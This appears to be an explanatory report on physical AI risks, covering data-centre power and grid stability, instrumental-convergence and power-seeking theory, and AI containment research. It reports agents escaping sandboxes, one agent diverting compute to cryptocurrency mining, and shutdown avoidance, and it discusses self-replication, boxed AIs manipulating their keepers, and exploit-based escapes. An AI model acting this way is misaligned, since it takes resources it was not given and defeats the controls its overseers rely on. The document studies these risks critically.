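# Risks of AI systems acting on the physical environment: power draw and escape from containment

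## How AI systems draw power and act on the world

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that need hardware, electricity and a connection to something before they can affect anything. Two groups of physical risk follow from these needs. First, AI uses a lot of electricity, which can strain power supplies, raise prices, pollute the air near generators and disturb the grid. Second, some AI systems now operate computers, networks and machines, and they can escape the limits people set for them. Both groups of risk depend on connected physical equipment, from a single chip to a regional power grid.

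### From the chip to the grid

Modern AI runs mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A commercial AI server, also called a node, commonly holds eight GPUs and draws 10 to 20 times the power of a traditional business server, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), an analysis of off-grid power for AI in the United States. Servers sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. One widely used rack from the chipmaker NVIDIA holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts (kW), about as much as 100 American homes, while racks outside AI commonly draw 10 kW, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin rack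 draws 190 to 230 kW.

A data centre houses rows of these racks and the equipment that cools them, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. In AI data centres, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers then release the heat outdoors.

Electricity drops in voltage in several steps on its way to the chips. Transmission lines carry it at high voltage to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for local use. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) describes a layout in which a transformer at the site lowers the voltage from 35,000 volts to 415 or 480. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a power converter with a battery behind it. Converters in the rack turn alternating current into direct current, and a last converter beside the processor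 delivers about 1 volt.

Some electricity is lost at every step on the way to the processor. Mughees and colleagues put the losses at 2–3% in distribution around the site, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack's power supply and 8–12% in the regulators next to the chips. These losses compound, so 77–85% of the energy on this path reaches the processor. Cooling uses additional power. Epoch AI, in its public database of large AI data centres, estimates that a whole facility draws 20–50% more power than its computing equipment does.

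### Training a model and running it

Developers first train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it reproduces the patterns in the data. They then run the finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference. Training a leading language model recently took around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, while a single chatbot reply takes around 10<sup>14</sup> (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). One training run therefore takes roughly as much computing as a trillion replies, but companies also use many times the computing of the final run on experiments that never become products.

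The two activities draw power from the grid quite differently. A training job occupies thousands of GPUs for days or months; Meta used 16,000 for its Llama 3 405B model. Each chip calculates its share, then all of them must exchange results before any can continue. The job also stops at intervals to save its progress. Mughees and colleagues describe how such pauses can cut a facility's power draw from nearly full towards an idle level of 20–25% within seconds, after which it can rise again just as fast.

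The power draw of inference rises and falls with user demand, which is higher by day than by night, and operators cannot postpone a request without making someone wait. Researchers disagree somewhat about how steady this load is. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) classes it as smooth, while the GPU measurements in Mughees and colleagues' review show irregular bursts. Most of the difference is probably due to the scale of observation, because bursts on single chips tend to even out over many users.

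### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Energy is the total used over time, so a load of 100 MW that runs for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh.

A data-centre campus with a capacity of 1 GW, running at 80% load all year, would use about 7 TWh (0.8 GW × 8,760 hours). The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts the consumption of all the world's data centres in 2025 at 485 TWh in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The campus would account for about 1.4% of that total and use as much electricity as roughly 660,000 average American households, based on Ostrovsky's figure of 29,000 watt-hours a day per household.

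The 80% figure is on the high side. Epoch AI reports that large AI data centres typically run at an average of 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At 60%, the same campus would use 5.3 TWh. The campus's size is realistic, since Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, at 1,246 MW for the computing equipment alone.

Total energy use and peak power bear on different risks. Energy use over a year determines fuel use, emissions and most of the bill, while peak power determines whether the lines, transformers and power stations can handle the load. A more efficient model uses less energy per answer, but peak power may not fall if the owner fills the freed chips with more work.

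### Why a grid must balance every second

A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so generators must produce electricity at almost the same moment customers use it. North America has four large grids, which engineers call interconnections. The generators on each grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls; the reverse happens when supply exceeds demand.

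The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for these grids, compares a grid to a water tank in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). The generators are pumps, the customers draw water, and the water level is the frequency, which operators must keep within very tight limits. The spinning mass of the generators cushions the first instant of any mismatch between supply and demand. Automatic governors then raise or lower the output of each machine, and control rooms correct what remains over the following minutes.

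This works because most customers are small and unrelated. Their refrigerators and air conditioners switch on and off at different times, even in a heatwave, so most of their peaks don't coincide. Engineers measure this with a diversity factor, the sum of all customers' individual peaks divided by the peak of their combined demand. If 100 homes each peak at 5 kW and the factor is 2, the local line has to carry 250 kW rather than 500 kW. Bashir and colleagues give a usual range of 1.4 to 3.0 for residential lines.

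During training, the power draw of tens of thousands of GPUs rises and falls together. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of an AI data centre's rated server capacity within one second. On a 1 GW campus, a swing of half that capacity would be 500 MW, before any on-site batteries smoothed it.

### Agents, sandboxes and containment

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a machine's controls. The model writes a command, ordinary software around it runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. An agent asked to fix a faulty program may read the files, change a line, run the tests, find a new error and try again, often without anyone approving the individual steps.

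An agent's tools determine what it can do to the world. With a command line, it can alter or delete files. With access to a company's cloud account, it can start servers and spend money, and with the controls of a pump or a laboratory robot, it can move physical materials. Agents also use more electricity than chatbots. According to the IEA, agentic tasks, reasoning and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

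A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can use. In daily work, it limits the damage from mistakes. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, it deletes only a copy. In safety tests, a sandbox lets researchers give an agent a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer, with a dummy as the target. Containment is broader and covers all the software, network and hardware barriers that limit what an AI system can reach. These include sandboxes, passwords, firewalls and physical cut-outs that stop a machine regardless of the commands it receives.

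An AI agent needs some access beyond its containment to be useful, so its operators deliberately leave openings, such as a connection for downloading software or a channel for returning results. A fault in any of these openings can let the agent out. An escape occurs when an AI system reaches files, networks or machines outside its containment, as agents did on several occasions in 2026. The term applies regardless of motive, so an agent that gets out through a connection somebody forgot to close has escaped even if it doesn't intend to stay outside. Loss of control is a much stronger term for a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Most conceivable escapes fall well short of this because someone can still shut the system down.

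### Three routes to physical harm

People can build more computing capacity than the power supply can support, data centres can draw power in ways that disrupt the grid, and an AI system can itself take resources or act outside its limits. Only the third risk requires an AI system to do anything wrong. The remedies differ because the decision that matters in each case rests with different people, or with no one.

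The harm from each route can be ordinary or catastrophic. Ordinary harm is limited in area and time, and the usual institutions can repair it. Harm becomes catastrophic when it deprives a large region of power, water or medical care for longer than the region's reserves last, or when nobody can stop it.

Overbuilding results entirely from human decisions. Technology companies order the computing, utilities agree to connect it, and regulators decide who pays for the new lines. The danger comes mostly from timing, because a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build and the corresponding grid work takes 5 to 10 years, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). Location also matters. Bashir and colleagues calculate that a 10 GW training campus, about eight times the size of Colossus 2, would draw the equivalent of 6% of peak demand in the territory of PJM, the grid operator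 for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, but 39% in New England.

The ordinary harms of overbuilding are higher bills, long waits for a connection and local pollution. Ostrovsky cites a University of Tennessee analysis that found nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed gas turbines for its first Colossus data centre. A catastrophe would require demand to exceed supply by so much that grid operators cut off homes and hospitals for days, most likely in extreme weather. Operators can guard against this by refusing new customers, and Song and colleagues report that Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had paused new connection applications. Ostrovsky expects American supply to keep up because companies that can pay for the chips can also pay for the power. This is a good argument about money, but it is weaker about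 time because companies that can pay still have to wait for transformers.

Electrical disturbances involve no decision at the moment of harm, because the equipment carries out protective settings that engineers at the data centres and their suppliers chose long before. When lightning or a broken part causes a short circuit on a transmission line, the voltage dips for a fraction of a second until automatic switches isolate the fault. The batteries in a data centre take over at once to protect the computers. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that many systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but that some count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, move the whole load to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

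This is sensible for one building, but when many neighbouring buildings do it together, the grid suddenly has far too much generation, and both frequency and voltage rise. PJM reported such a load loss, a sudden and unplanned drop in demand, of about 3,800 MW in Virginia in July 2026. Operators can do little while it happens, because the reductions and oscillations described in NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) take place within seconds. Data centre owners are mostly the ones who could prevent them, but NERC addressed its alert about these loads, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), to the companies that plan and run the grid, and the measures were not mandatory even for them.

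The disturbance remains an ordinary harm if control rooms restore normal conditions within minutes, or if the damage is limited to poor power quality for nearby homes and hospitals. After a loss of about 1,500 MW in July 2024, the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled in roughly four minutes. The disturbance would become a catastrophe if it caused a cascade, in which abnormal voltage or frequency makes more equipment disconnect, including power stations, and each disconnection worsens conditions for the rest. The size of the grid matters a lot. By Song and colleagues' figures, 3,800 MW is about 0.6% of peak demand on the interconnection that covers eastern North America. Ireland's data centres have a capacity of only 1,260 MW, but that is 18% of peak demand on the island's grid.

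When an AI system acts outside its bounds, the system itself chooses the harmful step, although a developer trained the model and an operator gave it a task, tools and permissions. It may take resources, such as computing time on someone else's servers, or send commands to equipment that had no part in the task. An agent may do this without malice, getting around a barrier merely because the barrier kept it from finishing its task.

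In an ordinary case, an agent would run up a bill, delete data or halt a production line, and its owner would then withdraw its access and repair the damage. A catastrophe could happen if the agent reached equipment on which many lives depend, or if people lost control of it. The IEA warns that AI makes cyberattacks easier and more powerful, while the energy sector is becoming more exposed as it grows more digital. People might lose control through self-replication, for instance, in which a system copies itself onto other hardware and starts the copy there. Physical requirements make this somewhat harder. A copy of a very large model needs powerful servers, electricity and cooling, and Epoch AI points out that the cooling equipment of the biggest data centres is visible even in satellite images. Smaller models need far less, however, and a copy on a few rented servers would be much harder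 to pick out among legitimate customers.

An AI agent's actions can also change how much power a data centre draws. Software schedules the centre's jobs, and starting or stopping a large one changes demand by hundreds of megawatts. An agent in charge of that schedule could disturb the grid by mistake, without leaving its sandbox.

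## Theory: would a capable AI take ever more energy and material?

An AI agent may take more computing time or electricity than its owners intended because its task was badly worded. Some theorists expect the same behaviour even when the task is harmless and well worded, since energy and material help with nearly any task. If they are right, the amount a capable system takes would depend mostly on how much it can get.

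### Why almost any goal might call for resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its best-known early form in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm, because almost all advanced systems would protect themselves from harm, guard their goals against alteration, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, though they involve no hunger or ambition. A system whose only goal is to play good chess, for example, can examine more moves if it has more processors, and the processors need electricity. Omohundro concluded that designers would have to take active steps to keep such systems from doing harm.

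Energy, money and staying switched on are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with many other aims. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, which summarizes the arguments of Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, applies the thesis to space, matter and usable energy, which a system can turn into more hardware, backups and protection whatever its goal.

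In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the extreme outcome infrastructure profusion, in which an AI system converts large parts of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal and destroys what people value as a side effect. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) recount a similar example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

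Bostrom argues that even a goal with a limit could lead an AI to keep taking more energy and material. A system told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain it has counted them correctly, so another sensor or another computer would always raise its chance of success a little. But this argument holds only if the system gives no weight to anything else. If it also gives weight to the electricity bill, or to the people who live where the sensors would go, it will stop counting quite early. Much of the later dispute is about whether real AI systems would have such competing concerns.

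### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically, using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and a value close to 1 describes a very patient agent.

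Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to a single end state, A. The right path leads to a junction, from which the agent can choose among three end states, B, C and D. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there for good. For a very patient agent, the reward in the end state outweighs anything it collects on the way, so the best policy is to head for the end state with the highest reward. If each end state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, all four are equally likely to have the highest, so there is a three in four chance that the best policy is to go right.

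The proportion rises with the number of end states on the right. With 99 of them, the best policy goes right for 99 in 100 goals. If A stands for being switched off, this is a simple argument that most goals give an agent a reason to stay on.

The theorem doesn't need random draws. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, and in 18 of these the 10 goes to a state on the right. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled, then at least as many reassignments of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The proof also requires that the remaining outcomes don't overlap with either set.

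They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it in a state s as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. E is the average over the possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, the agent's power is the average of the best reward still open to it. This is 1/2 at A, where only one draw is left, and 3/4 at the junction, where the agent can take the best of three. Going right is thus optimal for most rewards and also gives the agent more power.

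The same reasoning applies to more complex settings, such as the video game Pac-Man. A player next to a ghost may die immediately by going left, while the other directions leave thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own score.

The model, however, contains no fuel, metal or other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that keeping options open leads to accumulating resources at others' expense, and they state that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. More energy would serve most goals only if it made new outcomes possible and those outcomes were worth the effort of getting it. Neither condition obviously holds for a system that already has enough electricity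 to finish its task.

### What the theorem implies for trained systems

Two philosophers, Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad, have questioned how much the mathematics can predict about real AI systems, whose goals developers do not pick at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applied decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to an agent with randomly selected desires. He found that such an agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires and keeping its options open. His list does not include acquiring resources. These biases give an agent a reason to avoid running out of power, but not clearly a reason to take over a second power station.

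Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports Gallow's further argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with. Thorstad mainly objects that writers move too quickly from the usefulness of power to a forecast of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, electricity might help an AI system with every one of its tasks, yet the system might still be unwilling to black out a city to get it. A forecast of catastrophe needs evidence about how the system weighs such harms, which the theorem does not provide.

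Thorstad also objects to the counting of states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. In the fork example, if A becomes five separate end states, the right-hand path is best only three times in eight. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much the same, then we can learn very little about what the agent will do from the number of states in a model, and this applies to the original argument for avoiding shutdown as well.

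The "three in four" figure depends on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes, which is a serious problem for anyone who reads it as a probability about real machines. The problem is less serious for Omohundro's simpler observation that a system usually cannot finish its task once someone switches it off.

Thorstad's last objection concerns the reassignment of rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of shuffling his values among these actions would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he is lucky not to be one, because his upbringing never shuffled his values in this way. Training similarly favours some goals heavily over others.

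Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that some reassignments are likelier than others in practice and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they warn that rewards without an incentive for harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended this reply in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assumed that an agent had learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training, and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Elstner, in a forum discussion of the theorems, concedes that Turner's own results concern a whole collection of possible agents but thinks this later work bears more directly on individual ones. It does, but Thorstad's objection still applies to situations that training did not cover, because the result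 depends on how likely each of the remaining goals is.

Experiments show that training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Thorstad describes one that learned to chop trees as fast as possible in a simulated world with plenty of them, then cleared the forest when researchers moved it to new surroundings. He considers such examples weak evidence about advanced systems because the agents were very simple. He argues that language models understand moral limits much better. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

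A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act, because the model has nothing to gain and no tools to use. An agent called ROME did divert computing capacity to cryptocurrency mining during its training, without being asked. That episode is evidence that trained agents sometimes take resources they were not given, but not that they would take as much as they could.

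Other critics challenge the concepts in the argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and disputes that existing accounts can support its frightening conclusions. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its present goals. If so, an AI system would have one less reason to build defences to protect them.

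On balance, the theory gives fair reason to expect an AI to take some resources that people don't want it to take, wherever more resources would help with its task and nothing in its training weighs against taking them. The theory can't be used to predict how much it would take.

### Machines that build machines

Energy use could also grow enormously without any AI system seeking power, because people found it profitable. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe one such possibility, an "industrial explosion" in which robot factories build more and better robot factories in a feedback loop. Today's economy cannot grow this way because factories cannot produce the workers that new factories need.

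Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of physical production into stages. AI systems would first direct human workers. Better planning and advice, along with office workers moving into manual jobs, might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, based partly on the fact that American manufacturers produce roughly half the value of their own physical capital each year. Much smaller machines might eventually copy themselves within days or weeks. They base this last estimate on animal populations, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

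The evidence gets weaker with each stage. The one-year figure has some basis in national accounts, which record what factories produce. The animal comparison shows only that physics allows rapid copying, because rats reproduce but don't make computer chips or power lines.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses more detailed data. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, took the United States government's tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He replaced human labour with robots and computers, then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. In his model, output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the owners reinvested only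 half of the output, it doubled every 20 months.

Energy is one of the slower-growing parts of this economy. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double from today's equipment and another two to double again. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would stretch the overall doubling time to nearly two years. *The Industrial Explosion* drew a related objection from a reader, that solar-powered factories could not copy themselves as fast as it suggests. A solar economy cannot double before its panels have generated as much energy as it took to make them.

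Binder's figures describe what an economy could do if every necessary task were automated. He considers current AI far from that point and assumes that investors would put in large sums once AI reached it. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems right, because the tables are good evidence that factories can produce more factories quickly, but they don't show whether governments would allow it or whether robots will be able to do all the work.

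### When waste heat becomes the limit

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. An economy run by AI could, in principle, endanger people without any hostility, for example through its waste heat. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The more heat industry adds, the warmer the planet must become before it radiates heat as fast as it gains it.

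The following calculation illustrates how long growth would have to last for the heat to matter, and is not a forecast. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts) of sunlight, and 1% of this is 1,200 TW. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a 1% increase in radiation requires a temperature increase of about 0.25%. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), so its temperature would have to rise by roughly 0.6 °C.

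That figure excludes feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C with feedbacks included. The waste heat in this example would heat the planet about 60% as strongly as that doubling, so the eventual warming might be nearly 2 °C. The oceans would delay much of it by decades.

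Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. Their power draw would have to grow about 22,000-fold, or a little over 14 doublings, to reach 1,200 TW.

| Pace of growth | Time per doubling | Time until waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Rats in good conditions, from Forethought | 6 weeks | about 20 months |
| Automated industry with 2017 methods, from Binder | 1 year | about 14 years |
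| The same without fossil fuels | 2 years | about 29 years |
| The IEA's projection to 2030, continued indefinitely | slightly over 5 years | about 75 years |

Binder's slower start for electricity makes only a modest difference. If the first two doublings took six years each and the rest took one year each, electricity use would reach 1,200 TW in about 18 years. Starting from total energy use shortens the time considerably. People use about 20 TW for all purposes, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, an essay on a trade website, so fewer than six doublings would reach 1,200 TW. The essay assumes much slower growth, tenfold per century. At that rate, waste heat would reach the 1% mark in about 180 years and exceed all the sunlight that falls on the Earth in about 400.

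The most important premise is that growth continues at the same pace through all the doublings. Binder's tables describe an economy as it was in 2017, and he expects cheap oil to run out after severalfold growth and the technology to change completely within a few doublings. Demand is another problem. He estimates that it would take more than ten times today's physical output for everyone in the world to live like a wealthy American, not counting new goods that cheap production would make affordable. An energy supply of 1,200 TW is 60 times what people use now, so much of it would probably serve something other than ordinary human consumption, such as an AI system's own goals or military competition between states.

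The source of the energy matters just as much. Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway, so a solar-powered economy adds heat only to the extent that its panels are darker than what they cover. In Forethought's estimate of how many robots the Earth could support, Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet, about 10<sup>16</sup> watts, which would run 100 trillion humanoid machines at 100 watts each. Generating that much power from nuclear fusion would warm the planet by about 5 °C before feedbacks. Solar panels would cause much less warming but would cover an enormous area. Fossil fuels would cause trouble much earlier, because the carbon dioxide they release traps far more heat than burning them gives off.

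The calculation also assumes that the machines stay on Earth, since equipment in space can radiate its heat without warming the planet. It further assumes that nobody stops the growth in time. With yearly doublings, the direct warming would still be below 0.1 °C three years before the 1% mark, so temperature readings would provide little warning. The power plants would be obvious, however, because data centres alone would pass today's total human energy use after about eight and a half doublings, when their heat still amounted to less than 0.02% of absorbed sunlight.

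Whether governments would act on such a warning depends on politics. Binder doubts that a ban could last, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be vastly richer than its neighbours. But his argument is about the first few doublings, when growth brings wealth and weapons. It becomes much weaker once further growth makes the growing country too hot to live in, unless an AI system has by then taken the decision about whether to keep growing away from people.

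## Theory: can a capable AI be contained?

If training cannot guarantee that an AI system leaves other people's resources alone, its owners can try to keep those resources out of its reach. Computer scientists studied this problem in ordinary software decades before AI agents became a concern. They soon found that preventing a program from affecting anything outside its container makes it safe but also useless.

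### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, such as a company that gives its payroll to a program that calculates taxes. The operating system can stop the program from opening the company's other files, but it is much harder to stop the program from passing the payroll to whoever wrote it. The confinement problem is how to run a program so that it can send information only to the customer who called it. Lampson pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves no evidence.

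He sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. Storage includes any file the program can write and an outsider can read later. A legitimate channel is an output the program has to produce anyway, such as the bill for its services, whose amount could hide a few bits of information. A covert channel is one that nobody built for communication. For example, a program can slow down the machine it runs on, and another program there can read the changes in speed as a code. Information theory shows that a suitable code can get a message through even if the signal is very faint, as long as the effect isn't zero.

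Total isolation, under which the program may not call any other program, would prevent all of this. Lampson rejected it as impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead to confine every called program that the customer does not trust, and to let the customer decide in advance what goes into the remaining channels. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system would add meaningless activity to hide the program's real pattern. Since this may use a lot of resources, he also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

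### Putting an AI in a box

Lampson's program leaked data to its dishonest author. A capable AI might instead find a channel and use it for its own purposes, and that channel might be the person who reads its output.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an Oracle, an AI that researchers keep isolated and use only to answer questions. Even if the isolation has no faults, the answers affect the world because people act on them. A clever enough Oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its keepers, or give answers whose consequences lead to its release. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

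Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked how to build a container in which researchers could safely test an AGI whose abilities and motives they don't know. The container has to stop the AGI from tampering with its surroundings and keep the researchers' observations accurate. Their example is an AGI that plays Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number its memory can hold. An AGI that sought only a higher score, and did not have escape as a goal, might do the same and then escape by using a flaw in the software that imitates the games console to run code on the server.

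Researchers would find out whether a capable AI is safe to test mainly by testing it, so the container has to work before they know whether the system is safe. Babcock and colleagues want the container to block unintended channels, protect the logs and shut the AGI down if it misbehaves. They also want it to let researchers repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards and prevent separate experiments from communicating. Keeping the computer off any network, known as an air gap, does little to meet most of these requirements. It doesn't protect the test records, and developers may still connect the machine to something to get around a technical problem.

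The human gatekeeper is another weak point. Babcock and colleagues cite role-plays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded gatekeepers to let him out despite their financial incentive to refuse. Others later repeated the result. These role-plays show that persuasion can work, but they are too few and informal to show how often an AI would succeed.

Stronger containment usually makes the AI less useful. Babcock and colleagues call a measure light if it burdens developers little, like an off switch within easy reach, and heavy if it severely hampers the AI's development or use, like restricting its answers to a few multiple-choice options. They expected competitive projects to reject heavy measures, so they recommended several layers of lighter barriers, with alarms that go off when the AI breaks through one. No software available in 2016 met all their requirements, but they believed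 someone could build software that did.

An Oracle restricted to multiple-choice answers can still pass information out. A choice among four answers carries two bits, so ten questions allow about a million combinations. Twenty bits are far too few to hold a copy of the AI, but a single answer could still be dangerous advice about how to run a dam. Limiting the number of bits doesn't restrict what people do with the information they receive. An AI agent that sends emails and starts servers can pass out much more information than an Oracle.

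### A proof that no perfect check exists

Containment would be much easier if people could check every action in advance and block only the harmful ones. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021) that no general check of this kind can exist for a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than the best human minds.

Their proof uses a result of Alan Turing's from the 1930s. Some computer programs finish, or halt, while others run forever. Turing proved that no procedure can always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will halt and halting otherwise. The procedure would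 be wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm as follows:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can always decide whether a given program, with a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. T runs in isolation and hurts nobody by itself. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if T halts, and causes none if T runs forever, because it never gets to the harmful step.
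4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T halts. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

They define containment as a control procedure that stops a program if it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Such a procedure would first have to determine whether the program would harm people, so it cannot exist either. To apply the result to a superintelligence, they assume that the system can simulate any program and carry out at least one harmful act.

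The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the system being intelligent. It also applies to the apps on a phone, since a programmer could write a version of HaltHarm for a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident enough in practice. They doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because systems that learn are harder to predict. This worry is reasonable, but it is based on what such a system might be able to do, and the theorem adds little to it.

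### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but people can still prove that particular programs are safe. In areas such as train scheduling, engineers do this through formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard this can be with the busy beaver problem, which asks how many symbols a very small program can write before it halts. When they wrote, there were still about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody had proved to run forever. A group of mostly amateur mathematicians solved the five-state case in 2024, even though no general method can solve the problem for all sizes.

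Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted classes of programs are no help with a superintelligence, because its designers would write it in a language that can express any program and give it the state of the world as input. The choice of language matters less than they suggest. A program that prints a greeting and stops is easy to check in any language, and a limit on running time removes the halting problem by forcing the program to stop. The input is a much bigger obstacle. To find out whether an agent's email will lead somebody to open the wrong valve, a checker would have to predict how people and machinery will behave, which nobody can do reliably even when the program halts at once.

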